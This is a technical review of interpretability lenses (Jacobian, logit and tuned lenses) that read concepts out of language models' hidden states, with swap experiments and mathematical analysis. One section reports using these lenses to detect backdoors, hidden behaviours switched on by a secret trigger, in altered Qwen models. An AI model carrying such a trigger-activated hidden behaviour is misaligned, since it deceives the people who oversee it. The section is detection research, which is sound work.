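Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100, so a layer's number is its depth as a percentage. They compared the top tokens of the three lenses on six prompts. Four of them show the pattern:

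| Prompt | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step question about Mars | "color", then "Mars", then "red" | Fragments, then "Mars" and "red" | "red" from 38% of depth |
| Opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | "Chinese", "opposite", "big" or "large", then the answer | The same without "Chinese" | The answer |
| Sequence of a fluorescent protein | A coherent series of concepts | Mostly noise | The next letter of the sequence |
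| Face drawn in text characters | A coherent series of concepts | Mostly noise | Blank space |

The tuned lens still shows the intermediate steps in some layers, where "Mars" and "big" appear in its list below its predictions of the output. In the last few layers, all three lenses agree on the next token.

An arithmetic prompt gives a stricter test because the order of the steps is known. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the Jacobian lens, 21 reached the top rank first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last layers. The researchers then transplanted states between runs of the model and found that each step affected the answer at the depth where the lens had shown it.

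A larger comparison used six sets of prompts where the model must work out a known concept that appears neither in the prompt nor in its next token. The sets cover multi-step facts, word associations, translation, order of operations, rhymes and misspelled words. A lens recovers a concept if it ranks the concept among its top $k$ tokens in any layer, and the score combines the results for many values of $k$. The Jacobian lens scored best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and associations, and substantial on the rest. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes.

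Counting a success when the intermediate concept appears in any layer favors lenses whose readouts change with depth, because a lens that shows the same answer throughout has fewer chances to include the concept. This is a reasonable way to test for skipped steps, but it doesn't penalize a lens for showing irrelevant words in the other layers.

### Removing and swapping concepts

A lens could show "spider" even if the model computes the answer from something else. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues changed the state along the direction each lens associates with the concept. For the Jacobian lens, a token's direction is its row of $W_U J_\ell$.

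In the first experiment, they set the state's component along this direction to zero and measured the KL divergence between the old and new outputs. On multi-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's directions. However, zeroing a component also removes its usual value, which later layers may depend on.

Swapping two concepts is more informative, because it predicts a particular new answer. Put the directions for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix $V$, and let $c = V^{+}h$ be the state's coordinates along them, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The swap is

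$$h' = h + V(\text{swap}(c) - c)$$

If the state has 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves it with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything at right angles to the two directions stays the same. After this swap, Claude's answer changed from "8" to "6".

On 50 two-step factual prompts, swapping in a random concept of the same kind made the answer matching the new concept rank first 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the other two lenses' directions worked substantially less often in all three models.

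The direction for "ant" might contain some "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To rule this out, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. The concept swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer.

They also built concept directions without a lens, by averaging states from prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They split each direction into a part made up of 25 Jacobian-lens directions, which typically held 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When they held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder worked on only 6%. This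 is the best evidence that the lens finds something the model depends on, because the concept directions were built without it.

Even so, a word in the readout may not affect the task at hand. While Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed Claude's answer when it was asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when the task was to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

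### What the tuned lens is for

The tuned lens was built to decode next-token predictions, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's output best at every depth. The Jacobian lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. They regard this as a strength, because the Jacobian lens isn't meant to anticipate the output. Part of the gap may come from the lens's lack of an offset and its averaging over later positions, neither of which helps predict the next token.

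The recovery test, by contrast, puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage. In every prompt, the hidden concept differs from the next token, so a lens that predicted the output perfectly would never rank the concept first. On the association and rhyme prompts, the next token at the chosen position is a period or a line break, so the tuned lens can reveal little there. The prompts in the table were also chosen to show the weaknesses of the two older lenses. These results show that the tuned lens is poor at finding hidden steps, but they don't show that its predictions are wrong.

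Researchers also use the tuned lens to find the depth at which a model reaches its answer, and this defense does not cover that use. In the Mars example, the tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of depth, but the swap experiments suggest that models generally depend on the intermediate concept before the answer starts to matter. The tuned lens may therefore place the answer too early on multi-step questions. Its early "red" could be a good guess from partial information, made before the model has finished the computation.

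The tuned lens's good results on the earlier causal tests are consistent with the swap experiments. Causal basis extraction ranks directions by their effect on all tokens. The swap experiments on Claude use the direction that a lens assigns to one word, which is usually not the word the model is about to output.

A lens can do well on the first test and poorly on the second. Suppose the model stores "Mars" along one direction, and the tuned lens's direction for "Mars" has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with it. Removing the component along the lens's direction then removes 0.7², or about half, of what the model uses. The lens is still sensitive to a direction that matters, but its direction for "Mars" is not the best one for changing that concept.

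Each lens also has an advantage on the test closest to its definition. The Jacobian lens's direction for a word is by definition the one in which a small change raises that word's score the most on average, so we should expect changes along it to have large effects. The definition does not guarantee that inserting "ant" will produce "6", though, so the swaps are better evidence than the removals.

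### Single words, straight lines and early noise

The Jacobian lens can only show single tokens. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so readers have to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to it, and the researchers averaged the model's states just before the word. They then subtracted the average for the other words and corrected for how the coordinates vary together. The template lens can read and swap words longer than one token. For example, replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the nationality that Claude gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

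The template lens complicates the argument against correlational methods. It uses no causal measurements and, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips to the answer. Yet on the 50 two-step prompts, it found slightly more intermediate concepts than the Jacobian lens, although its swaps worked slightly less often. A correlational lens can therefore find intermediate concepts. The tuned lens's training target, the full next-token distribution on ordinary text, may matter more than the fact that it is correlational.

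The lens also treats the rest of the network as linear. This approximation works for small changes around a given state, but the lens applies one average matrix to whole states from every context. Some readouts make no sense even in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the cause is noise from the averaging, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that people fail to recognize.

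In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The paper leaves open whether these layers lack content or hold it in a form that the average matrix cannot decode. The answer matters for the paper's division of the network into three bands.

### Average slopes and fitted slopes

Two later papers ask what the average Jacobian measures. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, start from a result called Stein's lemma. Let $f$ be the map from an early state $h$ to the average of the present and later last states. If the early states follow a Gaussian distribution, then

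$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The left side is the average Jacobian, which measures the average effect of small changes. The right side is the matrix that linear regression would find by fitting the last states directly, as *Jump to Conclusions* did for the last state at the same position. For Gaussian states the two matrices are equal, so a causal and a correlational lens would be the same, at least if the regression has the same target.

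The average slope and the regression slope can differ greatly for other distributions. For example, suppose a single coordinate has $f(h) = h^2$, where $h$ is 0 in nine texts out of ten and 10 in the tenth. The slope of $f$ is $2h$, which averages 2. The regression line passes through (0, 0) and (10, 100), so its slope is 10. The whole gap comes from one rare, large value, and hidden states are known to contain such values.

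Yan and colleagues measured errors from nonlinearity and non-Gaussian states in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink as the source layer gets closer to the last one. They suggest that this explains the noisy early readouts. That is plausible, but we can't tell from large approximation errors whether the early states contain anything to decode.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the Gaussian argument because of these extreme values. They also note that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians in the average, and show large differences between the two in four open models. Their own account splits the lens's sensitivity to a direction $v$ into three factors:

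$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect on the last states. The other two factors, both between 0 and 1, give the share of the effect that remains after averaging over later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and then over contexts ($\rho_c$). For example, suppose a change along $v$ moves the last state by (1, 0) at one later position and by (−1, 0) at the next. The average size $a$ is 1, but the two effects cancel, so $\rho_\tau$ is 0 and the lens maps $v$ to zero.

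The Jacobian lens therefore favors information that has a lasting and consistent effect, such as the topic of a document, over information that changes from word to word, such as parts of speech. Gurnee and colleagues found that low-level features such as syntax mostly lie outside the directions their lens picks out. They attributed this to how the model organizes its processing, but some of the pattern may come from the averaging.

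Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences with three hidden variables. In one experiment, they changed how fast each variable cycled through its values. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every run for one layer and in all but one run for the other. They also propose a family of lenses that weight later positions by a wave of a chosen frequency $\omega$:

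$$J_\ell^{\omega} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{context}}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{\tau=1}^{H} e^{-i\omega\tau}\,\frac{\partial h_{L,t+\tau}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the distance to the later position and $H$ is the largest distance included. At $\omega = 0$, this is an ordinary average over later positions. Higher frequencies pick up faster-changing information. This worked in the toy models but has not been tested on a language model.

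### Variants and open models

Other groups can test the method on open models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, announced the release of the code and an online demonstration. The released code sums the effects over later positions instead of averaging them. For texts of equal length, this is the same as counting every pair of positions equally and multiplying the matrix by a constant factor that the final normalization removes.

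Yan and colleagues ran the lens on Qwen3-8B with the same six kinds of prompts. They found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a close neighbor, and others involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, many others. They then built lenses from only the strongest pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept ranked in the top 10:

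| Pairs kept | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.71 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.60 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 |

Keeping 20% helped most with translation, where the count rose from 40.07 to 48.40, but did not help with multi-step facts, where it went from 16.58 to 16.35. A higher count means that a concept shows up in more places, not necessarily that the lens finds more of the concepts. Before the end of the network, the standard lens matched the next token in an unbroken run that averaged less than one layer. This agrees with the finding on Claude that the Jacobian lens is a poor early predictor of the output.

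Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey introduced a more elaborate variant, the J++-lens, in 2026. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes it, the method sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately for each. It also changes the backward pass to stop noise from building up through the normalizations and feed-forward networks. The final matrix is a weighted sum of the eight averages, with weights chosen so that the lens shows the intermediate step on a set of practice questions. One question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, for which the lens should show "heart". Having only eight weights per layer leaves little room to memorize answers. Still, fitting the lens to hidden steps makes it less independent than the plain Jacobian lens, so its success on similar questions is weaker evidence.

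The same paper used the lenses to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a secret trigger switches on, in versions of Qwen3.5-4B. It decoded the difference between the weights of the original and altered models, and checked how high a word describing the hidden behavior ranked. For a model trained to bring up whales, the results were:

| Lens | Median rank across layers | Rank after combining layers |
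|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 48 | 28 |
| Jacobian lens | 7 | 43 |
| J++-lens | 2.5 | 1 |

The Jacobian lens improved the median rank across layers in 10 of 12 tests, but it usually made the combined rank worse because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers. The J++-lens gave a better combined rank than the logit lens in all 12. Both newer lenses gave mixed results when the researchers decoded differences between hidden states instead of decoding weights.

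The lens's directions can also influence models outside Anthropic. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) used the average Jacobian to find directions matching words for doubt and certainty in three reasoning models. Pushing the state along the difference between the doubt and certainty directions could make a model hesitate even on simple questions. Combining readings of the state along these directions with the spread of the output probabilities predicted wrong answers better than established methods did.

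A small test on GPT-2 by a self-described beginner failed to replicate the results. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and do not know whether smaller ones organize their concepts in the same way, so the failure could be due to the model, the lens or the way the test was run.

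## The case for keeping the untrained lens

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both depend on a sample of text, so a different sample gives a different lens. The logit lens uses only the model's weights. It has no extra parameters that could learn the answer, it works on any model or training checkpoint without data, and it is exact at the last layer. Some researchers keep using it for these reasons, although they know it reads early layers badly. They also argue that it mostly fails by missing information, so a clear reading is good evidence even though a blank one is not. This argument holds only for some kinds of reading.

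### What a fixed direction proves

A trained probe can find an answer that the model never uses. On states with 4,096 coordinates, a linear classifier with an offset can typically fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 4,097 examples. Testing on new examples exposes this memorization, but it doesn't show whether the model uses a real pattern that the probe has found.

The logit lens is also linear when it chooses between two tokens. With RMSNorm, it ranks token X above token Y when

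$$(u_X-u_Y)\cdot(\gamma\odot h_\ell) > 0$$

where $u_X$ and $u_Y$ are the tokens' rows in the unembedding. The state's size drops out because it doesn't affect the ranking. Nobody chose this direction to suit the task, so the lens has no opportunity to fit the labels.

*Overthinking the Truth* (2023), a study of prompts with wrong labels, treats success with the lens as stronger evidence than success with a probe. If the lens is accurate at some layer, a probe could be too, because it could use the same direction, but an accurate probe doesn't imply an accurate lens. The lens also uses a direction that the model itself decodes from at the end. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) repeats the argument and adds that low accuracy with the lens doesn't show that a layer lacks the answer.

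*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (September 2026) gives some support to this ranking. The study looked for the true answer inside Minerva-7B on 29 prompts that the model had answered falsely. The logit lens found it in 21 cases, the Jacobian lens in 25 and a linear probe in 14. Removing the probe's direction from the hidden states restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts, while removing the direction for the false word restored it in 11. The paper concludes that the Jacobian lens is worth fitting to detect the truth but not to remove what suppresses it.

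The gap between the two lenses is hard to judge from so few prompts. Their results differed on four, and the Jacobian lens did better each time. A fair coin would give a result this lopsided with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if the same lens did better every time, the results would have to differ on at least six prompts to meet that threshold.

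The logit lens adds no parameters, which also makes results easier to compare. Two equally accurate translators for the same model can disagree on the top token, whereas everyone who uses the logit lens gets the same readout if they handle the final normalization in the same way.

However, even an untrained lens can add something to its output that is not in the hidden state. The model's training fitted the unembedding and the normalization gains to the last layer, and GPT-2's normalization adds a constant that favors common tokens whatever the state contains.

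### How much a clear reading is worth

A reading is weaker evidence the more often the lens gives it when the content is absent. Suppose a lens is biased toward "dog" and ranks it above "cat" on 95% of image patches that show a dog, but also on 80% of those that show a cat. A "dog" reading then favors a dog by 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1, which is almost no evidence. The lens ranks "cat" higher on 20% of cat patches and 5% of dog patches, so a "cat" reading favors a cat by 4 to 1.

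Vocabulary bias can therefore produce readings that are clear but wrong. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. The paper trains a small adapter that turns image patches into vectors the model can process like tokens, then uses the lenses to compare two words at each patch. In images with a cat and no dog, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the cat's patches until about layer 45 of 78.

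They corrected for this by subtracting the rate of false "dog" readings on cat patches from the rate of correct ones on dog patches, so a lens that always outputs "dog" scores zero. In the made-up example, the difference is 15 percentage points.

The lens can easily rank the right word above one alternative by chance, but ranking it first among 32,000 is much harder. A fixed bias can't do this for many different prompts, because it favors the same tokens every time. If the lens shows "flower" for prompts about flowers and "mountain" for prompts about mountains, the difference has to come from the hidden states.

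### Looking for English inside Llama 2

The best-known deliberate choice of the logit lens over the tuned lens is in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues asked whether Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English, use English as an intermediate step when they work in other languages.

They tested models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the translation task, a prompt might give four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate. The other tasks were repeating a word and filling in a missing word in a sentence. For the Chinese tests, every correct answer was a single token with a single-token English equivalent, so the researchers could read the probabilities of both tokens directly at each layer.

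A tuned lens seemed likely to hide the signal under study. Suppose the state for "fleur" decodes as "flower" with 80% probability, while the model's final output is the Chinese word and gives "flower" only 1%. Training the lens's translator on this example pushes the logit for "flower" down, with a gradient of 0.79. The paper says this objective would "optimize away" the signal.

This was a prediction rather than a measurement, and it may have been too strong. Researchers usually train translators on ordinary text. If that text is mostly English, a state close to "flower" will often lead to an English word, so training is less likely to suppress it.

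With the logit lens, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. On the translation and missing-word tasks, the probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle layers and fell again, while that of the Chinese word overtook it and climbed steeply over the last five layers. The pattern also appeared for German, French and Russian, and in Mistral-7B. But when the task was to repeat Chinese words, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word.

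A general bias toward English tokens can't fully explain these results, because the lens found the right English word for each prompt, but it could explain why the English word scored higher than the Chinese one. Every prompt in the Chinese tests requires a Chinese answer, so late layers might add the same "write Chinese" component each time, and the logit lens would leave it out. The middle layers hold the word's meaning in a form close to English, but they may already hold the target language too.

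Wendler and colleagues similarly think the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, and doesn't literally translate into English first. They also suggest that the state carries information about the target language in directions that the lens can't detect.

Their account of the first half of the network is weaker because it rests on the lens showing no clear prediction there. They suggest that these layers are still building a representation of the input and are not yet predicting the next token. As support, they report that token energy, a measure of how closely the states line up with the rows of the unembedding matrix, was low in early layers. But this measure uses the same matrix as the lens, so it would also miss a prediction in a different encoding.

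One later example supports both the finding and the choice of lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the logit lens and the Jacobian lens showed English words before the Chinese answer, while the tuned lens put the answer first. But the logit and Jacobian lenses use the same unembedding, so they may share any bias it has toward English words.

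### Three comparisons from 2026

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to replace the logit lens, but they still call the logit lens "quite useful in practice". They prefer it to the tuned lens for inspecting computation because the tuned lens tends to skip to the answer. In their experience, the tuned lens hasn't added useful information to what the other two lenses provide.

They also compared the lenses at each depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using ordinary text to see how often the readouts agreed:

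| Depth | What the lenses show |
|---|---|
| 0% to 33% | No two lenses agree, and none gives meaningful readouts |
| About 38% to 58% | The Jacobian lens starts to find intermediate concepts, while the logit lens mostly doesn't |
| About 62% to 92% | The logit lens finds them too, and its readouts move toward the Jacobian lens's |
| Last few layers | All three lenses agree on the next token |

On this model, using the logit lens instead of the Jacobian lens mainly loses coverage of about a fifth of the network. This ranking of the lenses applies only to finding intermediate concepts, not to predicting the output.

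*Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026) studied whether an open model can stand in for a closed one when researchers want to explain the closed model's answers. It used the logit lens on five open models to measure how the log-odds of "true" against "false" changed at every layer when one sentence at a time was deleted from a yes/no question's prompt. It then measured how well one model's changes predicted another's. This agreement was close to zero for the first 55% of depth and rose to about 0.40 by the end.

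Replacing the logit lens with tuned lenses made no clear difference, even though the tuned lenses' translators were trained on questions from the same dataset. That training should have made early signs of the answer easier to detect. However, the check was small, covered only a few depths and used a different training budget for each model.

The study also uses an unusually loose measure of agreement, squared correlation, which stays the same if we add a constant to all of one model's values or multiply them by a constant. The result supports using the logit lens to compare inputs on a fixed pair of answers, but it doesn't show that the two lenses give similar predictions.

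In the same study, the depth at which the logit lens became accurate depended strongly on what was measured. Its full distribution came within 0.1 nats (0.14 bits) of the final one only in the last one to three layers, but the log-odds for true and false questions began to separate earlier, in the second half of the network.

The third comparison, the vision study, found neither lens consistently better. In GLM-5.2, the logit lens's margin between dogs and cats was weak and unstable before about layer 50, and fell to zero near layers 25 and 41 to 43. The Jacobian lens distinguished the two starting at the first layer. In Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the Jacobian lens was weak and the logit lens gave stronger readings in late layers.

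Lee and colleagues also tried to change the models' answers by adding the Jacobian lens's direction for "cat" to the image positions of dog pictures. In GLM-5.2, this raised "cat" above "dog" in at least 22 of 24 combinations of image and layer. Adding the unembedding's direction for "cat", which the logit lens reads, did so in at most one. In the Qwen models, the Jacobian directions changed the answer in at most 1 of 12 combinations. GLM-5.2 was also the only one of these models in which the Jacobian lens read well.

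The study is too small to show why. The dog-and-cat test used 12 images, and the paper describes the Qwen readings without giving figures. The models differ in family and adapter training as well as size. Image positions are also an unusual test, because the adapter's vectors are no closer to the model's word embeddings than random vectors are. The study does show that the Jacobian lens isn't always the better choice, even in current models.

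### When the untrained lens is a sound choice

The logit lens works well for showing that a late layer contains a particular word, especially one that differs from the model's output. Training the lens on that output could remove such a word, as Wendler and colleagues feared. The depth at which readings become useful depends on the model and the task. Useful readings began at about 50% of depth for English words in Llama 2, 62% for concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 64% for images in GLM-5.2.

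The word should also be absent when its content is absent. Testing this requires control prompts, like the cat pictures, and a check across the whole vocabulary where possible. A second control is to repeat a measurement along random directions. *Surrogate Fidelity* found that agreement between models at the last layer was about 0.11 along random directions, so roughly a quarter of the 0.40 had nothing to do with the answer.

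Comparing the logit lens's readouts across prompts at the same layer is safer than interpreting a single readout. The lens is also useful for surveying many models or checkpoints, where training a translator for each would take a lot of compute and could introduce differences of its own. Its probabilities are poorly calibrated before the last few layers.

The logit lens is also the wrong tool for showing that information is absent or for finding the first layer where it appears. Across 15 vision-language models, *LatentLens* found interpretable words at only 24% of image positions with the logit lens, compared with 68% using its own method. That method also requires no training. It compares each state with stored states from about three million image captions and takes words from the closest matches. An AI judge made these ratings and agreed with human annotators 84% of the time, so the exact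 figures are uncertain. Still, at most of the positions where the logit lens found no interpretable words, it probably missed information that was there.

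## Whether early predictions come from the state or the learned offset

A tuned lens could do well on early layers without using information from the state. Its translator adds the same learned offset for every text. If this offset mostly determines the predictions, the lens gives nearly the same list of common tokens for every text, and its early predictions reflect the model's average output rather than anything in the state. A comparison with the logit lens can't rule this out, because a lens that ignores its input can easily beat the logit lens in early layers.

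### The best prediction without reading

Take a lens that returns the same distribution $q$ for every text, and write $\bar p$ for the model's average output. Since $\log(p/q) = \log(p/\bar p) + \log(\bar p/q)$, the tuned lens's training loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\big] + D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

Only the second part depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = \bar p$. The best constant prediction is therefore the model's average output, and its remaining loss is the average KL divergence of the model's individual outputs from that average. The second part is also the lens's vocabulary bias. The best constant lens therefore has zero bias, so low bias is not evidence that a lens uses information from the hidden state.

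The missing-constant example, without normalization, shows how good a constant can look:

| Lens | Loss | Vocabulary bias | Probability of X in the two texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.53 bits | 0.45 bits | 27% and 5% |
| Best constant lens | 0.16 bits | 0 bits | 50% and 50% |
| Logit lens plus the offset (2, 0) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 73% and 27% |

The constant lens has less than a third of the logit lens's loss, even though only the logit lens gives X a higher probability in the right text.

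A real offset can probably come close to this constant. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction in the unembedding approximately encodes how often each token occurs in the training text. They fitted one vector to the log token frequencies, using the most frequent 70% of each vocabulary. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, passing this vector through the unembedding and the softmax produced nearly the right frequencies. A model's average output should be close to these frequencies. The lens's offset may match less exactly because it also has to pass through the final normalization, which restricts its length.

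### How a large offset drowns out the state

With RMSNorm, the normalized state splits into a part from the text and a part from the offset:

$$\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell) = \gamma\odot\frac{A_\ell h_\ell}{\text{RMS}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)} + \gamma\odot\frac{b_\ell}{\text{RMS}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)}$$

Normalization divides the translated state and the offset by the same number, which is larger when the offset is long, so a long offset reduces the state's effect on the logits. If the offset is ten times as long as the translated state and at right angles to it, the state's effect on every logit falls to about a tenth of what it would be without the offset. A 5-point lead in logits, or odds of 148 to 1, shrinks to half a point, or about 1.6 to 1.

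Suppose two texts produce the states (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the matrix is the identity. Without an offset, the lens gives X a probability of 88% for the first text and 12% for the second. With the offset (20, 10), the probabilities are 68% and 63%. The states still differ, but the lens now predicts X for both texts with similar confidence.

Training may produce such an offset because it lowers the loss. Where the unembedding turns early states into noise, the loss rises, and a long offset both supplies the average output and weakens the noise. Lombardo and colleagues leave the offset out of their geometric analysis of translators because it "only acts as a global translation". This is true before the normalization, but afterwards the offset also determines how much the state contributes to the prediction.

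### Removing the offset in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most direct test is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each vocabulary token, Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions that the tuned lens and the logit lens read. The tuned-lens direction depends on the translator's matrix but not its offset. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's depth, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the matrix was close to the identity.

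Even so, the two lenses' top tokens almost never agreed in these layers. When the researchers removed the offset, the KL divergence between the two readouts fell almost to zero. They conclude that the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the offset alone, "which means it is ignoring the input".

Only the first half of this conclusion follows from the test. In the missing-constant example, the ideal translator has the identity as its matrix and (2, 0) as its offset. Removing the offset gives exactly the logit lens, as it nearly does in Claude. But with the offset, this lens reproduces the model's output for both texts, which it could not do without using the state. The test shows that the correction is nearly the same for every text, but showing that the lens doesn't depend on its input would require the corrected readout to be nearly the same too.

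Gurnee and colleagues may still be right about Claude. An offset can only correct a readout if the differences between states already point in directions that the unembedding decodes correctly, and the logit lens's readouts in these layers are mostly noise. But they compare the tuned lens with the other two lenses, not with the model's average output. If the tuned lens's loss were no lower than the average output's, their stronger claim would hold.

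### Could training explain the near-identity matrix?

The matrix might also be close to the identity because of how the translator was trained. The standard recipe starts the matrix at the identity and trains for only 250 steps, and in some implementations weight decay pulls it back toward the identity. Training on most texts moves the offset in a similar direction, since the logit lens gives common tokens too little probability almost everywhere. The updates to the matrix differ from text to text and partly cancel, so they should build up more slowly. If training stopped early, the translator would have a useful offset and a matrix that had hardly changed.

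Some other networks learn in this order. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain conditions on the data, linear networks with offset terms first learn the best constant answer, even when the offsets start at zero. They saw the same early phase in image classifiers. Their proof assumes squared error and doesn't cover translators, so applying it to the Claude result is an inference. If the inference holds, longer training should change the matrix and lower the loss. If the loss stayed the same, an affine map could probably extract little more from the early states.

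Starting the translators at the identity doesn't always produce a constant lens, meaning one that returns the same distribution for any text. Pettyjohn and colleagues also started theirs at the identity and trained them on GPT-2 Small for 1,000 steps. At the earliest layer, their full-rank and rank-64 lenses had the same top token at 57% of positions. Two constant lenses would have the same top token at every position or at none, so at least one of these lenses must vary with the text, though this doesn't show that the variation is useful.

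The optimizer may matter as well. Lombardo and colleagues trained for 500 steps with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Parameters with small gradients therefore move faster than under the original recipe's plain gradient descent, which should make the matrix less likely to lag behind the offset.

### What a correct guess after one layer is worth

Lombardo and colleagues provide the best evidence that early readouts in newer models use the state. Their tuned lenses had a Hit@1 of about 0.28 to 0.33 after the first layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, although they give a figure of about 20% for two 32B models in their introduction. The logit lens had a Hit@1 of about 0.01 in the early layers. They don't report how well a constant guess or a guess from the current token would do.

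We can use another model, Pythia 6.9B, to estimate the score of a constant guess. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that the ten most frequent tokens make up about 33% of this model's final top guesses on Wikipedia text. Always guessing the most common of the ten would therefore score at least 3.3%, though probably nowhere near 33%, since even "the" makes up only 4% to 5% of the text.

Hit@5 gives a clearer comparison. After the first layer, Lombardo and colleagues' Hit@5 was about twice their Hit@1, or 56% to 66% (about 40% if we use the introduction's figure). In Pythia, a fixed list needs ten tokens to reach 33%, so a list of five would probably score lower. The models and texts differ, but a constant guess is very unlikely to explain the whole result.

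A guess based on the current token alone could explain much more of it. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for small sets of parameters that make this kind of next-token prediction. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters were enough to reproduce these predictions closely, with a surprisal correlation of 0.959. The largest share of these parameters was in the first layer's feed-forward network. The first layer also sharply shifted the hidden states from representing the current token toward representing the next one. If Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 work the same way, the state after layer 1 already contains a real but very simple prediction.

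It is harder to say how often such a prediction matches the final token. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) matched a language model's top prediction 78% of the time using rules based on counts of short token sequences. This is far above what the current token alone would give, because the rules could use up to seven tokens of context and the researchers chose the best rule for each prediction afterwards. Chang and Bergen's results suggest that the current token matters less in larger models, since the correlation between the full model's surprisal and that of a current-token predictor fell from 0.737 in Pythia 70M to 0.632 in Pythia 1B.

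Losses are more informative than hits here, because the constant lens's loss splits again. Let $\bar p_t$ be the model's average output over all positions where the current token is $t$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\bar p_t\,\|\,\bar p)\big]$$

The last term is what a lens gains by using the current token. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured a similar gap in its training text, the KL divergence between the frequencies of tokens that follow a given token and overall token frequencies. The average was 3.86 (5.6 bits if the paper uses natural logarithms).

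The constant lens's loss must be at least as large as this last term. Pettyjohn and colleagues' full-rank lenses for GPT-2 Small had an average loss of 0.78 bits over 12 layers, so the first four layers averaged less than 2.4 bits even if the last eight had no loss. The gap in the 2021 study was at least 3.86 bits. Unless it is much smaller for GPT-2, the lenses for at least some of the first four layers must be using the state. The first layer's lens could still do little better than a constant, because these figures are averages.

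Four layers are a third of GPT-2 Small's depth, and the offset accounts for the tuned lens's advantage over the same fraction of Claude's depth. The two results are compatible because an identity matrix with the right offset can decode the state, and a 12-layer model may also form predictions at an earlier relative depth than a much larger one.

### Why common tokens dominate the first guesses

The ten most frequent tokens make up more than 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions after the first layer of Pythia 6.9B. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* argues that the model relies on token frequency at this stage because early layers have gathered little context.

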